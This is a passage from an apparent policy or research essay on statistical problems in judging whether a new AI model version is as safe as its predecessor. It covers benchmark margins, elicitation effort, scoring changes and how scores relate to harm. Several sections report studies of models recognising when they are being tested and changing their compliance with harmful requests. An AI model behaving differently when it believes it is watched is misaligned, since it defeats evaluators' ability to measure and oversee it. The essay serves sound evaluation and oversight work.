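For rare harms, a developer may see no events. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the rate were known to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on this formula are also too narrow on other small tests, and recommends Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones instead. After zero events in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be 0.3% or slightly more, depending on the method. Even if the true rate rose tenfold between versions, from 0.01% to 0.1%, there would be about a one in three chance of seeing no events in 1,000 trials of each.

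### Twenty benchmarks at once

Under the EU Code, a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" only if it doesn't score higher than the reference model on any benchmark, apart from a "negligible" margin of error that Samwald and colleagues don't quantify. Without a margin, an unchanged model has roughly an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark, so it has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 benchmarks.

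A developer could instead fail a model only when a score rises by more than chance would normally explain. If each benchmark has a 5% false-alarm rate and the benchmarks are independent, an unchanged model still fails at least one of 20 benchmarks about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the 5% among the tests, which gives each one a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. This lowers the chance of failing an unchanged model to about 5%, but a score on any one benchmark then has to rise further before the model fails.

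The next table shows the downside of the wider margin for 20 benchmarks on which the reference model's true rate is 5%. Each version answers 500 separate questions per benchmark.

| Margin on each benchmark | Unchanged model passes | Model 1 point worse on all 20 passes | Model 2 points worse on one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points | 36% | 1% | 22% |
| 3.9 points | 95% | 62% | 85% |

The narrower margin rejects most models that haven't changed, and the wider one accepts most models that have become worse. If a developer averaged the 20 results, the 10,000 questions per version would reveal a general rise of 1 point about 93% of the time, but the average could hide a rise in one dangerous skill.

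Larger tests are a better remedy than looser margins. With 5,900 questions per benchmark instead of 500, a margin of about 1.1 points would keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Each model would have to give 118,000 answers, which is realistic if they are marked automatically but not if an expert has to read each one. The AI Office could also ask developers to name in advance a few benchmarks that will decide the result, so that they couldn't later drop the ones their model failed.

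### Unequal elicitation

More prompts reduce random error but not bias. If a test overstates the difference between two versions by 3 points, a larger test narrows the interval around an estimate that is still 3 points too high.

Testers can introduce this bias by working harder on one version than the other. If they spent a few days on the old version and a month on the new one, with better methods, a real fall in a dangerous ability can look like a rise. Commercial pressure could produce the opposite error if a team under a deadline tests the new version less thoroughly than the old one.

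A prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another, so giving both versions identical prompts doesn't solve the problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on others. It therefore applied the same procedure to every model. It used a fifth of the data to search a list of 20 questions for the combination that worked best on that model, then scored the model on all the data. Developers could likewise spend equal time and make an equal number of attempts at finding good prompts for each version, but they should score the versions on data they didn't use to choose the prompts.

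### Models that recognise tests

Even with equal effort, a comparison is unfair if one version behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which was which. Each model's score was roughly the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored higher than that company's older ones. Anthropic's newest model in the study was also its largest, so age may not be the only reason. But if newer models are generally better at spotting tests, comparisons with a predecessor will tend to be biased in a way that comparisons between models of the same age are not.

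A model can also get better at recognising tests within a single training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A developer that compares an early checkpoint with the finished model could therefore see behaviour improve partly because the finished model recognises more tests.

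Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and slightly further, to 12.2%, when the prompt presented the situation as real. One model complied about 30 percentage points more often when the request was hypothetical. The models were mostly small and some are old, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current flagship models. Still, the results show that a developer can't correct every score upwards on the assumption that all models behave better during a test.

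Some developers look for the problem by measuring how often a model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares these rates in safety tests and in ordinary use. Apart from one test of resistance to jailbreaks, the rates were similar, which suggests that the tests weren't obviously artificial. But the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this warning, because for all six models it examined, simple classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activations. It also points out that companies measure awareness in different ways, so readers can't safely compare their figures.

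### When the scoring changes

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons (the length of task that a model completes half the time). An unnecessary penalty in the calculation had made every model's curve of success rate against task length slightly too flat, which tended to lower the estimates for weak models and raise those for strong ones (METR, 2026). The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

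The error exaggerated progress because it did not affect every model equally. In an invented example, if correcting it leaves an old model at 5 hours but lowers a new one from 15 hours to 12, the apparent improvement falls from threefold to 2.4-fold.

Some legitimate choices of method matter even more. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7, while most models' estimates changed by 5% to 10%. METR also recalculated the estimate as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this performance would have been strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper. METR thinks that reasonable alternative methods generally give estimates within its published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. A modest difference between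 two successive models could therefore come entirely from how METR analyses the data.

The scoring method can also change the result of a safety test. Nayan and colleagues tested whether compliance changed in 140 combinations of model and framing. They found 21 significant effects when a language model judged the answers, but only one when they searched the answers for keywords. A developer that switched from keyword search to a language model judge between versions might mistake an effect of the new scoring for a change in the system's behaviour.

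New questions can have a similar effect. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates an older set of safety prompts. With the same judge, 14 models scored on average 0.06 points lower on the new set than on the old one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got perfect scores, but only because their companies' filters blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the model.

These errors are easier to fix than test recognition. A developer that keeps every answer can score both versions again with the same judge. It can also give the old version any new questions.

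### From scores to harm

A test can accurately measure how often an AI system gives harmful answers without measuring how much harm they cause. Suppose half the prompts in a test ask for help with fraud and half ask for help with weapons. In the new version of the system, the rate of harmful answers rises from 2% to 8% on fraud and falls from 6% to 4% on weapons. The overall rate rises from 4% to 6%, but whether the risk has risen depends on how often people make each kind of request and how much damage follows. The overall rate weights the two categories equally only because the test's designers wrote the same number of prompts for each.

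The score may also reflect the wrong kind of user. If a model's refusals vary at random, someone who asks 50 times gets at least one harmful answer 87% of the time from a version with a 4% rate and 95% of the time from a version with a 6% rate. Raising the rate by half therefore raises the persistent attacker's chance by less than a tenth. The full increase applies to a person who asks once and gives up, or who receives dangerous advice without looking for it.

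A harmful answer must also be useful to add to risk. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, models that outscored experts on biology tests gave novices much less practical help than expected from their scores. In February 2026, METR said it was still studying how benchmark success relates to real-world impact. Until researchers understand this relation better, a developer can treat a higher score as a reason to investigate but shouldn't report a 50% rise in harmful answers as a 50% rise in risk.

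### Settling a disputed comparison

Suppose a developer claims that its new version is no riskier and a critic disagrees. Before running another test, the two should agree on which harm they are measuring, how large a rise they would tolerate, and which result would settle the dispute. They would then give both versions the same prompts, drawn from many different sources, and collect several answers to each. They would put equal effort into elicitation for each version, and wouldn't tell the people or models scoring the answers which version had produced them. Qiu found that the results of a few earlier systems can predict fairly well how precise a test will be for a typical new one, so the two sides could estimate how large a test they need before paying for it.

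The critic would also need to check whether the result could reverse because a version recognizes that it is being tested. They could look for evidence by taking real conversations and having each version write new replies. This makes the test more realistic, but not perfectly so. Li and colleagues found that conversations kept traces of the original model even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages.

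If the result is still inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. With the original figures of 4% and 6%, a developer could release the system if the rule allows release unless someone proves that risk has risen, but not if the developer must first rule out a rise of more than 1 percentage point. The second rule is better for severe harms because the first rewards developers for testing less.
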